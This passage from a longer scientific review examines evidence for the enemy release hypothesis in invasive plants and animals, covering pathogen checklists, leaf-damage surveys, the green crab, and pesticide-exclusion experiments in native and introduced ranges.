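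Long parasite lists don't affect comparisons of how many animals are infected at each site. *Diversity, Loss, and Gain of Malaria Parasites in a Globally Invasive Bird* sampled blood from house sparrows at 58 localities on six continents and found that sparrows in newly colonised regions had not kept their native malaria parasites. The blood samples are better evidence of a real loss than a pair of checklists, but they can't show whether the loss helped sparrows spread, as the paper proposes.

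The error is most serious when researchers use range-wide lists to test whether successful invaders lost more enemies. Colautti points to studies in which birds with large native ranges were more likely to achieve large introduced ranges. These birds also tend to have long parasite lists, and so more parasites to "lose". The most widespread invaders would then appear to have escaped the most enemies, even if escape made no difference to their spread.

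## Fungi and viruses on 473 European plants in the United States

Charles Mitchell and Alison Power of Cornell University published the best-known count of plant enemies, *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (2003), alongside the comparison of 26 animal species. They found that European plants growing wild in the United States have on average 84% fewer species of fungi and 24% fewer viruses there than in Europe. Their study compares a total for Europe with a total for the United States, so it is open to the same objection as the starling checklists.

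Mitchell and Power picked 473 plants at random from all the flowering plants that are native to Europe and naturalised in the United States, meaning that they survive there in wild populations (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010, *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*). The sample should therefore include many harmless plants as well as serious weeds. They then searched databases for every virus, rust, smut and powdery mildew reported as a natural infection of each plant in each range. Rusts, smuts and powdery mildews are fungi that feed on living leaves, stems and flowers. The search covered only some of a plant's enemies, because it left out insects and the soil fungi that rot roots and kill seedlings.

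A plant that grows in more places is exposed to more pathogens, and many plants occupy a smaller area where they are introduced than where they are native. To allow for this, Mitchell and Power estimated each plant's range from the states or provinces where it grows and compared pathogen numbers at equal range sizes. The number of pathogens rose with range size on both continents, more steeply in Europe. But at the same range size, plants had fewer pathogens in the United States, so smaller ranges there cannot account for the difference.

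Adjusting for range size doesn't exclude pathogens that never lived where the founding plants came from, so some of these may be wrongly counted as escaped. Still, the plants almost certainly escaped some fungi. Wild plants have on average 3.1 of these fungi in Europe and about 0.3 in the United States. For this error alone to explain the difference, the founders' home regions would have had to lack about nine-tenths of the fungi.

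The result for viruses is much less robust, because the plants averaged only 0.49 recorded virus species each in Europe, so at least half had no recorded virus to lose. A 24% fall amounts to about one virus for every eight plants.

### Losses and gains

Both percentages are net figures. A plant can lose nearly all its old pathogens and still have almost as many as before if it picks up enough new ones. Let N be the number of pathogen species a plant has in its native range, e the share of them that it escapes, and a the number of new ones it gains for each one escaped. The plant loses eN species and gains aeN, so in the introduced range it has

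N − eN + aeN = N[1 − e(1 − a)]

and its net loss, as a share of the original number, is e(1 − a). In 2004 Mitchell published values of e and a for the 473 plants, with separate fungal figures for wild plants and crops.

| Pathogens | Plants | Species per plant in Europe (N) | Share escaped (e) | Gained per pathogen escaped (a) | Net loss, e(1 − a) | Species per plant in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
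| Fungi on wild plants | 401 | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.3 |
| Fungi on crops | 72 | 6.1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| Viruses on all plants | 473 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Combining the wild plants and crops gives the published 84% for fungi. It gives 25% for viruses, which differs from the published 24% only because of rounding.

The net loss of viruses was small mainly because more than half of the viruses that infect these plants in Europe also infect them in the United States, compared with 2% of the fungi on wild plants. New viruses also made up for a larger share of the losses than new fungi did. This is probably because rusts, smuts and powdery mildews tend to be specialists, while many viruses infect a wide range of plants. Such a virus can cross the ocean in one plant species and then infect another, and one already in the United States can more easily infect an introduced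 plant.

Crops escaped a smaller share of their fungi than wild plants did, and they gained more new ones, about 1.3 per crop on average compared with 0.2 per wild plant. Repeated shipments of seed and cuttings may have given crop fungi many chances to cross the Atlantic, as repeated shipments of rats did for rat parasites. Farmers also plant crops densely over large areas, where a fungus spreads easily. But plant pathologists examine wheat far more closely than they examine roadside weeds, so some fungi of wild plants may have reached the United States without anyone recording them.

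For 124 of the 473 species, the 2010 study adjusted for how many publications mentioned each plant. Agricultural use was still one of the best predictors of what share of its pathogens a plant had lost. The others were range size and time since introduction, which matters because plants accumulate pathogens over centuries. A plant's height, leaf type and tolerance of poor conditions hardly mattered. How fully a plant escapes its pathogens seems to depend more on its history with people than on its biology.

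The values of *a* are rougher than the totals, because a pathogen counts as new only if it does not infect the plant in Europe. Schertler and colleagues (2026), in *Are novel and co-xenic associations common*, tried to work out which introduced fungi and fungus-like organisms had encountered their host plants before, but could not classify 46% of the pairings because too little is known about where the pathogens come from.

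### The link with weed lists

Mitchell and Power's paper became influential because they also tested whether the plants that had escaped their pathogens most completely did the most harm. Among European plants considered harmful in the United States, those that had escaped more completely were more widely listed as damaging. For plants listed as noxious weeds, losing old pathogens and gaining few new ones both contributed to the pattern. UC Santa Barbara told the public that the plants most likely to become weeds were "those that have left behind the most pathogens". Ecologists still cite the result. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, for example, uses it to illustrate how people can free modern invaders from their enemies.

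This was close to the comparison of successful and unsuccessful species that Colautti and colleagues wanted, but weed lists are a poor measure of success. *Disease in invasive plant populations* (Goss and colleagues, 2020) defines noxious weeds as species that a government has designated, and each state decides which plants to assess and how. Beaury, Fusco and colleagues (2021), in *Plant regulatory lists in the United States are reactive and inconsistent*, found that the lists of neighbouring states had only 17% of their species in common. Being on many lists therefore reflects how much a plant worries officials as well as how well it grows.

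Inconsistency in the lists alone would weaken a real correlation but not create a false one. A false correlation could arise if something else affected both a plant's pathogens and its chance of being listed. Agricultural use could do this, because crops keep or replace more of their fungi than wild plants do, and a state is unlikely to outlaw a plant that its farmers grow. Crops would then have many pathogens and few listings, even if the pathogens had no effect on their spread. Time since introduction might have a similar effect, because a recent arrival has had little time to acquire pathogens and may alarm officials more than a plant that has been present since colonial times.

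A widespread plant tends to have more pathogens and can cause trouble in more states, so range size alone would make the most widely listed plants the least released from pathogens. Mitchell and Power found the opposite, which somewhat supports their interpretation.

The correlation also rests on little variation among wild plants. They escaped 98% of their fungi on average, so the worst weeds could hardly have escaped more than the others. A plant with three fungi in Europe has usually lost all three, whether it has spread across a dozen states or survives in only a few places. Any difference between weeds must come largely from viruses, from crops and from the few wild plants that kept or gained a fungus. Mitchell acknowledged in 2004 that the evidence was purely correlational, and called for experiments that manipulate pathogens in both ranges.

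### Plants of fertile habitats

A 90% net loss removes more pathogens from a plant that had ten than from one that had two. In *Synergy between pathogen release and resource availability in plant invasion* (2009), Blumenthal, Mitchell and colleagues examined this difference in 243 European species naturalised in the United States. They expected plants from resource-rich habitats to have more enemies, because such plants grow fast, devote few resources to defence and are nutritious. These plants did have more pathogens in Europe, so they could lose more when introduced to the United States.

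When two plants lose the same proportion of their pathogens, the one that had more in its native range loses a greater number. In the 2010 study, plants that were not adapted to harsh conditions had 57% more pathogens in Europe than those that were, but the two groups lost similar proportions. Comparing only proportions would miss the greater number lost by the first group, which is the advantage Blumenthal's team had in mind. Blumenthal's team suggested that fertile ground and a shortage of enemies help the same fast-growing plants. If so, the two explanations of invasion success conflict less than they first appear to, and land managers might weaken both advantages by reducing nutrients.

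The same pattern complicates the evidence from weed lists. Blumenthal and Mitchell's earlier analysis of 267 species, *Testing the resource-enemy release hypothesis* (2007), reported that plants of nitrogen-rich habitats were the most likely to be listed as noxious weeds. These plants had lost more pathogen species than others, but a smaller proportion of those they started with. They might be weedy simply because they grow fast on farmland, in which case weediness would still correlate strongly with the number of pathogens lost.

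Mitchell and Power's correlation concerned how *completely* plants had escaped their pathogens, so habitat is unlikely to have produced it and may have partly hidden it. Habitat could much more easily explain the university's statement that weeds had left behind "the most pathogens."

### North American plants in Europe

If losing pathogens generally helps plants spread, the pattern should also hold for North American plants introduced to Europe. Van Kleunen and Fischer (2009), in *Release from foliar and floral fungal pathogen species does not explain the geographic spread*, tested this with 140 species, using worldwide records of which fungi occur on which plants. They counted fungi that attack leaves and flowers, and measured success by how widely each plant had spread in Europe.

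The plants had escaped 58% of their fungi, well below the 85% and 98% in the table. Many of the missing fungi also live in Europe on other plants, and when van Kleunen and Fischer counted these as present, the estimate fell to 10.3%. For a plant with 100 fungal species in North America, 58 would be missing from its European records, but 48 of those would already be in Europe, leaving 10 absent from the continent.

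The true figure for escape probably lies between the two. A fungus that does not infect the plant does it no harm, so 10.3% understates the relief the plant gets now. Many fungal species also consist of strains that each attack particular hosts, so a species may be present only as a strain that cannot infect the plant. But some of these fungi may already be on the plant unrecorded, and others may reach it later, so the higher figure includes some escapes that are temporary or only apparent.

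The plants mainly escaped fungi that are rare in North America and affect few populations there. The clawed frog's parasites showed a similar bias, which weakens the case for enemy release.

Van Kleunen and Fischer found that plants that had escaped a larger share of their fungi had spread less widely in Europe. This is the opposite of what enemy release predicts, and it seems to contradict Mitchell and Power. But van Kleunen and Fischer measured how widely plants had spread, whereas Mitchell and Power used weed lists, which can include poisonous plants that cover little ground and leave out widespread plants that bother no one. The studies also covered different groups of plants, with different histories of trade bringing them and their fungi across the ocean. Viruses, which van Kleunen and Fischer did not include, are less likely to explain the disagreement because so few plants in the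 American study had any on record.

The negative correlation may also reflect the effect of a plant's spread on its fungi more than the reverse. As a plant moves into new regions, it meets more fungi, including some from its native range that arrived separately, and more botanists have a chance to record them. The 2010 study found that, among European plants in the United States, those with larger ranges had more pathogens. Even if escaping fungi helped a plant to spread at first, the most widespread plants could therefore end up with the least complete escape.

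For this reason, the European result is weak evidence against enemy release but better evidence against using lists of fungi to explain which plants spread. To tell cause from effect, researchers would need to know which fungi each plant had when it began to spread, and historical records seldom include that.

### A smut that crossed the ocean

Species lists can also fail to show a real loss of enemies, as they do for the white campion, *Silene latifolia*. This short-lived European plant of roadsides and field edges reached North America in the 1800s, probably by accident, and became a farmland weed. One of its enemies is the anther smut, a fungus that makes the flowers produce dark spores instead of pollen. Infected plants of both sexes become sterile, and pollinators carry the spores to other plants.

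Wolfe (2002), in *Why Alien Invaders Succeed*, surveyed 50 white campion populations in seven European countries and 36 in ten American states. The smut was present in 36% of the European populations and 8% of the American ones. He found it in every European country he visited, but in North America only in Virginia. It infected about 7% of plants in Europe and fewer than 1% in North America. Genetic evidence suggests that the American smut descends from a single population, probably in Scotland.

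A species list records the smut as present on both continents, so e and the net loss in the formula above are both zero, even though infection has fallen by at least 85%. The list also doesn't show how uneven the escape is. In one American population up to a fifth of the plants were infected, while most populations had no smut.

Lists of fungi and viruses also omit what may be the campion's worst enemy, a moth called *Hadena* whose caterpillars eat the fruit. Wolfe found it in more than 90% of European populations, where it destroyed almost a quarter of the fruit, and in none of the American ones. Attacked fruits that survived held 53 seeds on average, compared with 350 in undamaged ones. Together, the moth and the smut reduced the European plants' seed production by roughly calculated losses of more than a quarter. The adult moth is also one of the campion's main pollinators in Europe, so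 its absence could have harmed the American plants, though Wolfe noticed that they still produced large crops of fruit.

Wolfe counted infected plants and missing seeds, so these results are much stronger evidence of relief from enemies than a shorter list of fungi. But they aren't evidence that the relief made the campion more abundant. American populations averaged 46 plants and European ones 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wolfe also did not measure whether seeds or bare patches of soil limited the populations.

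## Leaf damage on 16 plant species in Europe and Australia

Wolfe measured damage on two continents, but for only one plant species. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) measured leaf damage on 16 species native to Europe and introduced to Australia, using the same method in both places. All 16 are non-woody and widespread in both regions, and they include white clover and field bindweed. The website Weeds Australia lists six of them as invasive.

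In 2019 the team sampled five sites in Europe, from Madrid to Tartu in Estonia, and seven in Australia, from Brisbane to Hobart. At each site they aimed to examine ten leaves on at least 12 plants of every target species they could find. They walked in a random direction and chose the first plant they met, to avoid favouring plants that looked especially chewed or healthy. Zoe Xirocostas then estimated by eye what percentage of each leaf herbivores had removed or damaged.

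Xirocostas made all 11,600 estimates, so differences between observers can't explain the difference between continents. She knew which continent each leaf was from and could have been biased towards the expected result, but the team also measured some leaves from each continent digitally, and her estimates were within 1% of those measurements. Unlike the length of a parasite checklist, average leaf damage does not increase with the number of places visited.

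The plants suffered about 6.6 times as much leaf damage in Europe as in Australia, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 14 times (log response ratio 1.88, interval 1.10 to 2.66). The interval is wide despite the thousands of leaves because leaves on the same plant tend to have similar damage, as do plants at the same site, so the precision depends mostly on the number of species (16) and sites (12).

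All 16 species had more leaf damage in Europe, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. If each species had been equally likely to have more damage in either region, the chance of all 16 having more in Europe would be about 1 in 65,000. But the species shared the same sites, so a general shortage of leaf-eating insects at the Australian sites could have reduced the damage to all of them there. The team did not measure damage to native Australian plants nearby, which would have shown whether only the introduced species had so little.

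The timing may also have exaggerated the difference. The team measured European leaves from May to July and Australian leaves from September to November, the seasonal equivalent of March to May in Europe. Leaves collect damage as they age, so the Australian ones may have had less time to be eaten. But the team considered both periods the peak growing season, and spring comes early in the warmer parts of Australia, so the plants may have been at a similar stage. The 16 species probably lost enemies, but the figure of 6.6 could be too high. The study did not test whether lower damage made the plants perform better.

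### Which species escaped most

The difference in leaf damage between Europe and Australia was much larger for some species than for others. Xirocostas and colleagues expected it to be smaller for plants that had been in Australia longest or had spread most widely there, because these plants have had more chances to acquire new enemies. Neither time since introduction (p = 0.13) nor range size (p = 0.66) significantly predicted how much damage a species had escaped.

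The team found no sign that the difference in leaf damage between Europe and Australia varied with temperature, rainfall, humidity or elevation. Average temperatures at the sites ranged from 5.3°C to 20.4°C, and yearly rainfall ranged from about 400 to 1,500 millimetres.

A sample of 16 species can rule out only strong relationships. A factor has to account for about a quarter of the variation among species to reach statistical significance. Time since introduction accounted for about 16%. If that were its true influence, a study of this size would fail to detect it roughly two times in three. The result therefore rules out time since introduction as the main reason that some species escaped more than others, but it could still have a smaller effect.

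Xirocostas and colleagues pointed out that their sample was large enough to show that plants introduced earlier now occupy larger ranges (p = 0.01). But that relationship accounted for 36% of the variation, and the sample may have been too small to detect a weaker one. They also argued that rough introduction dates were good enough, since any pattern that emerged from uncertain data would be more convincing. That is reasonable when a pattern emerges, but random errors tend to hide real relationships, so the rough dates are one possible reason for finding none.

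The paper suggests that biological control should work equally well in any climate, but its evidence does not support this. The team found no effect of climate on leaf damage at 12 sites, which is weak evidence that none exists. They also did not study whether herbivores kept the plants scarce, which is what biological control has to achieve.

The study also included only species that are widespread in Australia, so it could not make the comparison between successful and failed introductions that Colautti and colleagues had asked for. The ten species that Weeds Australia does not list as invasive also had less damage in Australia than in Europe, so reduced damage alone does not distinguish the invasive species from the others, although the size of the reduction might.

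*In poor taste* (Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the plants that were hardest to eat had escaped the most damage. None of the leaf traits tested in the same 16 species, including hairiness, toughness, cyanide-releasing compounds and phenolics (a group of chemicals that often deter herbivores), predicted how much damage a species had escaped. Combined scores for physical and chemical defence didn't predict it either.

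The small sample is again a limitation, and researchers may not have measured the traits that matter to insects. *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* recommends offering leaves to herbivores and seeing which they eat. Its researchers did this with five herbivore species and a South African beach daisy that now grows in Australia. A similar feeding trial with the 16 European plants would test palatability more directly than measuring leaf chemicals.

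### Lost pollinators

Plants can also leave behind species that help them, as white campion did when it lost a moth that both pollinated it and ate its fruit. The missed mutualist hypothesis is that introduced species are held back by the loss of mutualists, species that benefit their partners. In *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten European plants by watching their flowers for 15 minutes at a time, about 120 hours in total.

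Flowers received 2.6 times as many visits in Europe as in Australia, after the team adjusted for the number of flowers watched. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is about 1.3 to 5 times. The raw totals were closer, at 1,592 visits in Europe and 1,060 in Australia. European flowers also attracted 1.8 times as many kinds of visitor, counted in broad groups such as flies, beetles, and bees and wasps. Six groups visited bird's-foot trefoil in Europe, but the team saw no visitors to it in Australia.

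A visit does not always pollinate a flower. The team counted any invertebrate that touched a flower's reproductive parts, including spiders and grasshoppers, and did not measure how many seeds the plants produced. The review *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* reports mixed results from other comparisons of pollinators. A rhododendron received twice as many flower visits in Spain and Portugal as in Ireland, where people introduced it. A South American tobacco has lost half its pollinator species in South Africa but still receives visits at the same rate.

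The same ten plants had 5.8 times as much leaf damage in Europe, so they had lost proportionally more of their enemies than of their flower visitors. Xirocostas and colleagues concluded that the benefits of losing enemies outweigh the harm of losing pollinators, but this does not follow because the two ratios measure different things. A plant that already receives more pollen than it needs can lose 60% of its visitors without producing fewer seeds. Escaping leaf-eating insects also gains a plant almost nothing if they were eating very little of it. Comparing the two effects would require measuring both in the same unit, such as seeds per plant.

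The sample probably understates how much the loss of pollinators matters, because a plant that could not reproduce without its European pollinators would never have become established in Australia. The result also makes the leaf damage harder to interpret, because if the Australian sites had fewer insects overall in 2019, both leaf damage and flower visits would be lower there, even for plants that had left no particular enemy or pollinator behind.

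### Leaf damage around the world

Larger datasets give less support to the idea that introduced plants generally escape leaf-eaters. In *Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory* (2024), Galmán, Hahn and colleagues used surveys by a network of researchers in 34 countries who all followed one protocol. The surveys covered about 500 species, in 616 native populations and 172 introduced ones. Herbivores had damaged about 5% of the plant tissue in both groups. The 95% intervals were 2% to 10% for native populations and 3% to 9% for introduced ones, so the study could have missed a modest difference but is very unlikely to have missed a sixfold one.

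Galmán and colleagues also measured how evenly herbivores spread their damage among plants. Two populations can both lose 5% of their leaves on average, but if herbivores concentrate on a few plants in one of them, most plants there escape. The team used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every plant has the same damage and approaches 1 when a few plants have nearly all of it. It averaged 0.60 in native populations and 0.62 in introduced ones, so introduced plants had no clear advantage here either.

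Most of these comparisons involve different species in the two groups, which could hide an escape from enemies if people tend to introduce plants that insects like to eat. But the network had also surveyed ten species in both their native and introduced ranges and found similar damage in each. This directly conflicts with the result from Australia.

The results may differ because Australia's insects evolved far from European plants. A plant taken to a region with insects more like Europe's might escape less damage. The methods also differed. Xirocostas included sap-sucking and galls, which are swellings that insects cause in plant tissue, while the network recorded chewing and mining. The network's many observers probably made less consistent estimates, which would make a real difference harder to detect. It would be unwise to assume that the Australian figure applies elsewhere.

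*A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude* (Xu, 2021) combined leaf damage data for 1,098 species from studies published over several decades. Introduced plants generally had less damage than native ones, but the difference was significant only for woody plants. The 16 species in Australia were all non-woody, and the global evidence is weaker for that group. Xu's data came from studies that used different methods, which could hide a real difference, but that doesn't explain why the difference was clear in woody plants.

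*Exotic tree species have consistently lower herbivore load* (2023) also found less damage on introduced species, in an experiment with trees in Canada and Germany. Native and introduced trees grew together, so a general shortage of insects at one site cannot explain the difference. But some of the difference probably arose because introduced insects fed heavily on the native trees, which had not evolved with them.

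Xu also tested whether the difference between native and introduced plants changes with latitude. If it did, studies in the tropics and in cooler regions could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. *Biogeography of a plant invasion*, which studied a single invader, found such a pattern and suggested it would be common, but Xu found no sign of it across the 1,098 species. The published version of the network's study, *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory*, reports that average damage falls from 13% at the equator to 2% at 70° latitude, with a similar decline in native and introduced plants. These datasets strengthen the evidence from the 12 sites in Europe and Australia that climate has little effect on enemy loss.

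### Leaf traits of 27 invaders

If a plant has escaped its enemies for generations, its leaves might change. The evolution of increased competitive ability hypothesis predicts that the plant will evolve to put fewer resources into defence and more into growth. The shifting defence hypothesis predicts that it will produce more of the toxins that deter generalists, because those are the enemies that remain. Researchers usually test these theories by comparing the leaves of one invader in its native and introduced ranges, but leaves also vary with soil, light and climate.

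*Joining the locals* (Fridley, Griffin‐Nolan and colleagues, 2025) studied nine leaf traits in 27 invasive species in northern France, Japan and New York State, and also measured native plants in each place to account for differences between the places themselves. Japanese honeysuckle, for example, has 282 square centimetres of leaf per gram in Japan and 338 in New York, an increase of 56, which means its leaves are thinner or less dense in New York. But native woody plants average 302 in Japan and 355 in New York, a difference of 53 that has nothing to do with escaping enemies. The honeysuckle's increase therefore does not by itself show that the plant stopped investing in tough leaves because its enemies were gone.

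For seven of the nine traits, invaders generally shifted in the same direction as the difference between the native plants of the two regions. Some changes went in opposite directions depending on where a plant came from. Woody invaders from France had less cell wall material in their leaves in New York than at home, as the first theory predicts, while American ones had more in France. American invaders had lower levels of alkaloids, a group of toxins, in both France and Japan, although the shifting defence hypothesis predicts an increase. Black cherry, which contains far more cyanide-releasing compounds than most of the other plants, was about equally toxic in both ranges.

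Differences in soil could explain many of these shifts. The soil at the Japanese sites was acidic (average pH 5.1, compared with 7.3 in France), and leaves there contained about a third less protein than leaves in France. But Fridley and colleagues did not measure herbivores, so they could not rule out that each region's insects had shaped the leaves of both native plants and invaders. Leaves collected in the wild also can't show whether an invader has evolved or simply grows differently in different soil.

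The study is better evidence against the two theories about leaf defences than against enemy loss itself, because a plant can lose its insects without its leaves changing. It also suggests another explanation for differences in damage between continents. If soil and light alter how nutritious or tough a leaf is, insects may eat less of a plant in its introduced range even when just as many can feed on it.

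## Tests of performance in the green crab, soapbush and beachgrass

Surveys of parasites and leaf damage do not show whether introduced species do better because they have fewer enemies. Torchin, Lafferty and Kuris (2001), in *Release from parasites as natural enemies*, measured both enemies and performance in the European green crab. This shore crab now also lives on both coasts of the United States and in South Africa and Australia, and is a pest in most of those places.

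In Europe a parasitic barnacle, *Sacculina carcini*, grows inside the crab. It stops the crab from moulting, which it must do to grow, and blocks its reproduction completely. Parasitologists call such parasites castrators. Torchin and his colleagues trapped crabs in bays and estuaries in Europe and the introduced regions. They measured the width of the crabs' shells, calculated the weight of crab caught per trap, and dissected a sample from each site.

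Across 11 European sites, crabs were smaller where parasitic castrators infected a larger share of them, and that share accounted for 64% of the variation in average size. The fitted equation gives an average width of 45.5 millimetres where no crabs are infected and about 34 millimetres where half are. Traps also caught less crab at heavily infected sites, though infection accounted for only 36% of the variation in catch (12 sites, p = 0.039).

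Castrators infected 16% of European crabs on average, and the team found none in the introduced regions. Castrating barnacles infect some native crabs on the American east coast, but they have not spread to the green crab in the about 200 years it has lived there. Introduced crabs were 1.3 times as wide as European ones, and the catch per trap weighed 1.6 times as much.

The heavier catch in the introduced regions may reflect larger crabs rather than more of them. By the team's formula, a crab 1.3 times as wide weighs about 2.1 times as much (1.3^2.88). If the two averages are comparable, traps in the introduced regions caught roughly a quarter fewer crabs. Losing the barnacle may therefore have let crabs grow faster or live longer without making them more numerous.

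### Why the crab evidence is a correlation

Torchin and colleagues tested latitude, degraded habitat, larval worms and missing limbs as other possible causes of the European pattern. None was significantly associated with crab size or catch, but with so few sites, the tests could have detected only a strong association. Missing limbs indicate predation because a crab can shed a limb to escape an attacker. About 32% of introduced crabs and 24% of European ones had lost limbs, so the introduced crabs do not seem to have escaped their predators.

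Uninfected crabs were also smaller at heavily infected sites, and infected and uninfected crabs from the same site differed in size by only 0.2 millimetres on average. This is hard to explain by stunting alone, because if the barnacle stunted only the crabs it infected, uninfected crabs should have been as large at these sites as anywhere else. Perhaps some unmeasured feature of the sites, such as pollution, both kept crabs small and made them easier to infect.

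Torchin and colleagues rejected that explanation because infected crabs stop growing and so should be smaller than their uninfected neighbours even at a polluted site. They suggested that resisting the barnacle might slow the growth of uninfected crabs. But the lack of a size difference is puzzling under any explanation. Older, larger crabs may have had more time to pick up the barnacle, which would hide the stunting at polluted and clean sites alike. Pollution, or something like it, therefore remains a possible explanation.

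A more basic problem with comparing Europe to the introduced regions is that the crab has only one native range. Europe differs from California and South Africa in many ways besides barnacles, and catching more crabs would not change that. The European sites do allow a rough check. If castrators cause the pattern there, removing them from a population with the average infection rate of 16% should make its crabs about 1.15 times as wide and its catch about 1.5 times as heavy. Castrators could then account for most of the extra catch in the introduced regions, but only about half of the extra width. The team claimed only that the crabs' better performance "may be caused by reduced parasitism".

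An accidental introduction in Chesapeake Bay makes a causal role for parasites more believable. In the early 1960s, oysters shipped there from the Gulf of Mexico came with small crabs that carried another castrating barnacle. The barnacle spread to two local crab species, and both soon became rare. A third species, which had been rare and which the barnacle could not infect, became the dominant mud crab in the bay.

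Green crabs in Australia also fit the idea that parasites limit their size and numbers. They are large and abundant in Tasmania, where larval tapeworms seldom infect them, but neither large nor abundant in Victoria, where infection is common. The tapeworms mature in sharks and rays, and one ray species that often carries them is common off Victoria but absent from Tasmania's east coast. However, rays may also eat more crabs in Victoria, so tapeworms may not be the only cause of the difference.

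### Removing enemies in both ranges

Exclusion experiments avoid much of this uncertainty when researchers run them in both ranges. They measure the gain from removing enemies by comparing each treated plant with an untreated neighbour in the same soil and weather. Researchers then compare these gains between ranges, rather than the sizes of the plants, so differences between the continents matter much less.

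Suppose a plant grows by 10 grams in its native range and 14 grams in its introduced range, and that pesticide raises its growth to 16 grams in the native range and 15 grams in the introduced range.

| | With enemies | Without enemies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native range | 10 g | 16 g | 6 g |
| Introduced range | 14 g | 15 g | 1 g |

Release is the difference between the two gains, which is 5 grams. A simple comparison of plant sizes with enemies present would give only 4 grams, because the introduced range in this example is a slightly worse place to grow. Without enemies, a plant reaches 15 grams there and 16 grams at home, so the poorer conditions take away 1 of the 5 grams that weaker enemies add.

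Suppose that pesticide had raised growth in the introduced range from 14 grams to 20. The plant would still be larger there than in its native range, but pesticide would add 6 grams in both ranges, so there would be no release from enemies. Richer soil might explain the difference in size.

The result can depend on whether the scale is absolute or proportional. A rise from 10 grams to 16 and a rise from 14 to 20 are both 6 grams, but the first is 60% and the second 43%, so in proportional terms enemies still matter somewhat less in the introduced range. This is a problem when plants are several times larger on one continent than on the other, and researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

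### Soapbush and beachgrass

Soapbush, *Clidemia hirta*, is a tropical American shrub that has invaded Hawaii. In Costa Rica, part of its native range, it grows only in open ground, but in Hawaii it also grows in forest shade. To test whether natural enemies explain the difference, DeWalt, Denslow and Ickes applied insecticide and fungicide to plants in both habitats in Costa Rica and Hawaii (*Natural-enemy release facilitates habitat expansion of the invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta*, 2004).

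The pesticides helped only in the Costa Rican forest, where survival rose by 12% with insecticide, 19% with fungicide and 41% with both. They made no difference to survival in Hawaii, as enemy release predicts. The combined effect in Costa Rica was larger than the sum of the separate effects (31%), so insects and fungi seem to do more harm together than separately. An experiment with only one of the pesticides would have underestimated how much soapbush benefited from escaping its enemies.

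This result is more persuasive than a difference in plant size because it explains where the shrub lives. Enemies kill soapbush in the Costa Rican forest, where it is normally absent, but do little harm in the Hawaiian forest, which it has invaded. They may do more harm in shade because a plant with little light cannot easily replace the leaves it loses. In her dissertation, *The invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta (Melastomataceae)*, DeWalt (2003) also considered whether the Hawaiian plants had changed genetically. She concluded that their wider habitat and greater vigour seemed to be a direct response to having fewer enemies.

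Higher survival among treated plants does not necessarily mean that the population grows. Parallel experiments on houndstongue, a Eurasian weed that has invaded North America, also examined population growth. Schultheis (2015) reports in *The Role of Biotic Interactions in Biological Invasions* that reduced insect damage in the introduced range increased both the performance of individual plants and the growth rate of the population. North American land managers have since brought houndstongue under control with an imported insect, which is consistent with the idea that a lack of insects had helped it spread.

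People took European beachgrass, *Ammophila arenaria*, to California, where it has invaded coastal dunes. Beckstead and Parker (2003), in *Invasiveness of Ammophila arenaria*, found no sign that the grass performed better for having escaped harmful root nematodes (tiny worms). It had seemed an equally good candidate for enemy release because its roots have 10 recorded species of these nematodes in its native range and only 1 in California.

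The fungi on beachgrass roots may help explain this. The grass lost 8 of its 9 native species of root fungus but acquired 5 others, so it still has 6 in California. If the new fungi and the remaining nematode together do as much harm as the old enemies did, the grass has not benefited from losing them. The nematode loss may also be smaller than it appears, because the Californian count came from 40 plants in a single population and the European one from 192 plants in 16 populations. Either way, the list of missing species poorly predicted the effect on the plant.

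### Tansy and goldenrod

Soapbush and beachgrass differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one benefited and the other did not. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* describes an experiment that varied all three factors. It used tansy, a European plant that is invasive in the United States, and Canada goldenrod, an American plant that is invasive in Europe. Because the two species invaded in opposite directions, a difference between the continents would not look like release in both. If insecticide worked better in Europe, for example, it would create false evidence of release in tansy but false evidence against it in goldenrod.

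The researchers planted gardens in Germany, Hungary and Montana, with 90 small plots in each. Every plot held six plants: all tansy, all goldenrod, or three of each. They treated half the plots with insecticide over two summers, then weighed the plants. Afterwards they took soil from the single-species plots in Hungary and Montana, sterilised half of it, and used all of it to grow seedlings of both species in greenhouses.

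| Plant | Enemies removed | Gain in native range | Gain in introduced range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tansy growing alone | Insects | At least 10.4 g | None |
| Tansy with goldenrod | Insects | None | None |
| Goldenrod, alone or with tansy | Insects | None | None |
| Tansy seedlings | Soil organisms | 0.26 g | 0.22 g |
| Goldenrod seedlings | Soil organisms | 0.23 g | None |

Tansy had escaped the effects of insects but not those of soil organisms, while goldenrod had escaped the effects of soil organisms but not those of insects. A study that tested only one of these groups on goldenrod would therefore have supported or counted against enemy release depending on which group it tested.

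The goldenrod results also show that damage is a poor measure of performance. Insecticide reduced the number of damaged leaves on both continents, but treated plants weighed no more than untreated ones. Of the two European gardens, the one in Hungary had larger tansy plants, even though their leaves were much more damaged.

The evidence for release in tansy is good, but release explains little of the plant's success. Tansy grew at least 64 grams heavier in Montana than in either European garden, whatever the treatment. Removing insects in Europe added about 10 grams, roughly a sixth of that difference. The rest must have other causes, such as Montana's soil or climate, or enemies that the insecticide did not affect. Tansy has more than 169 species of plant-eating insect in its native range, and a comparison of plant size alone could easily have led someone to credit the whole difference to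 their absence.

The role of competition is less certain than the paper's title implies. Insecticide helped European tansy only in plots without goldenrod, perhaps because goldenrod hides tansy from its insects. But release is measured by the difference between the continents, and goldenrod had no clear effect on that difference (p = 0.44). Tansy in plots with goldenrod also had two neighbours of its own species instead of five, so its insects may have been responding to the scarcity of tansy rather than to the goldenrod. And because the United States had only one garden, a peculiarity of that site could be mistaken for a difference between continents.

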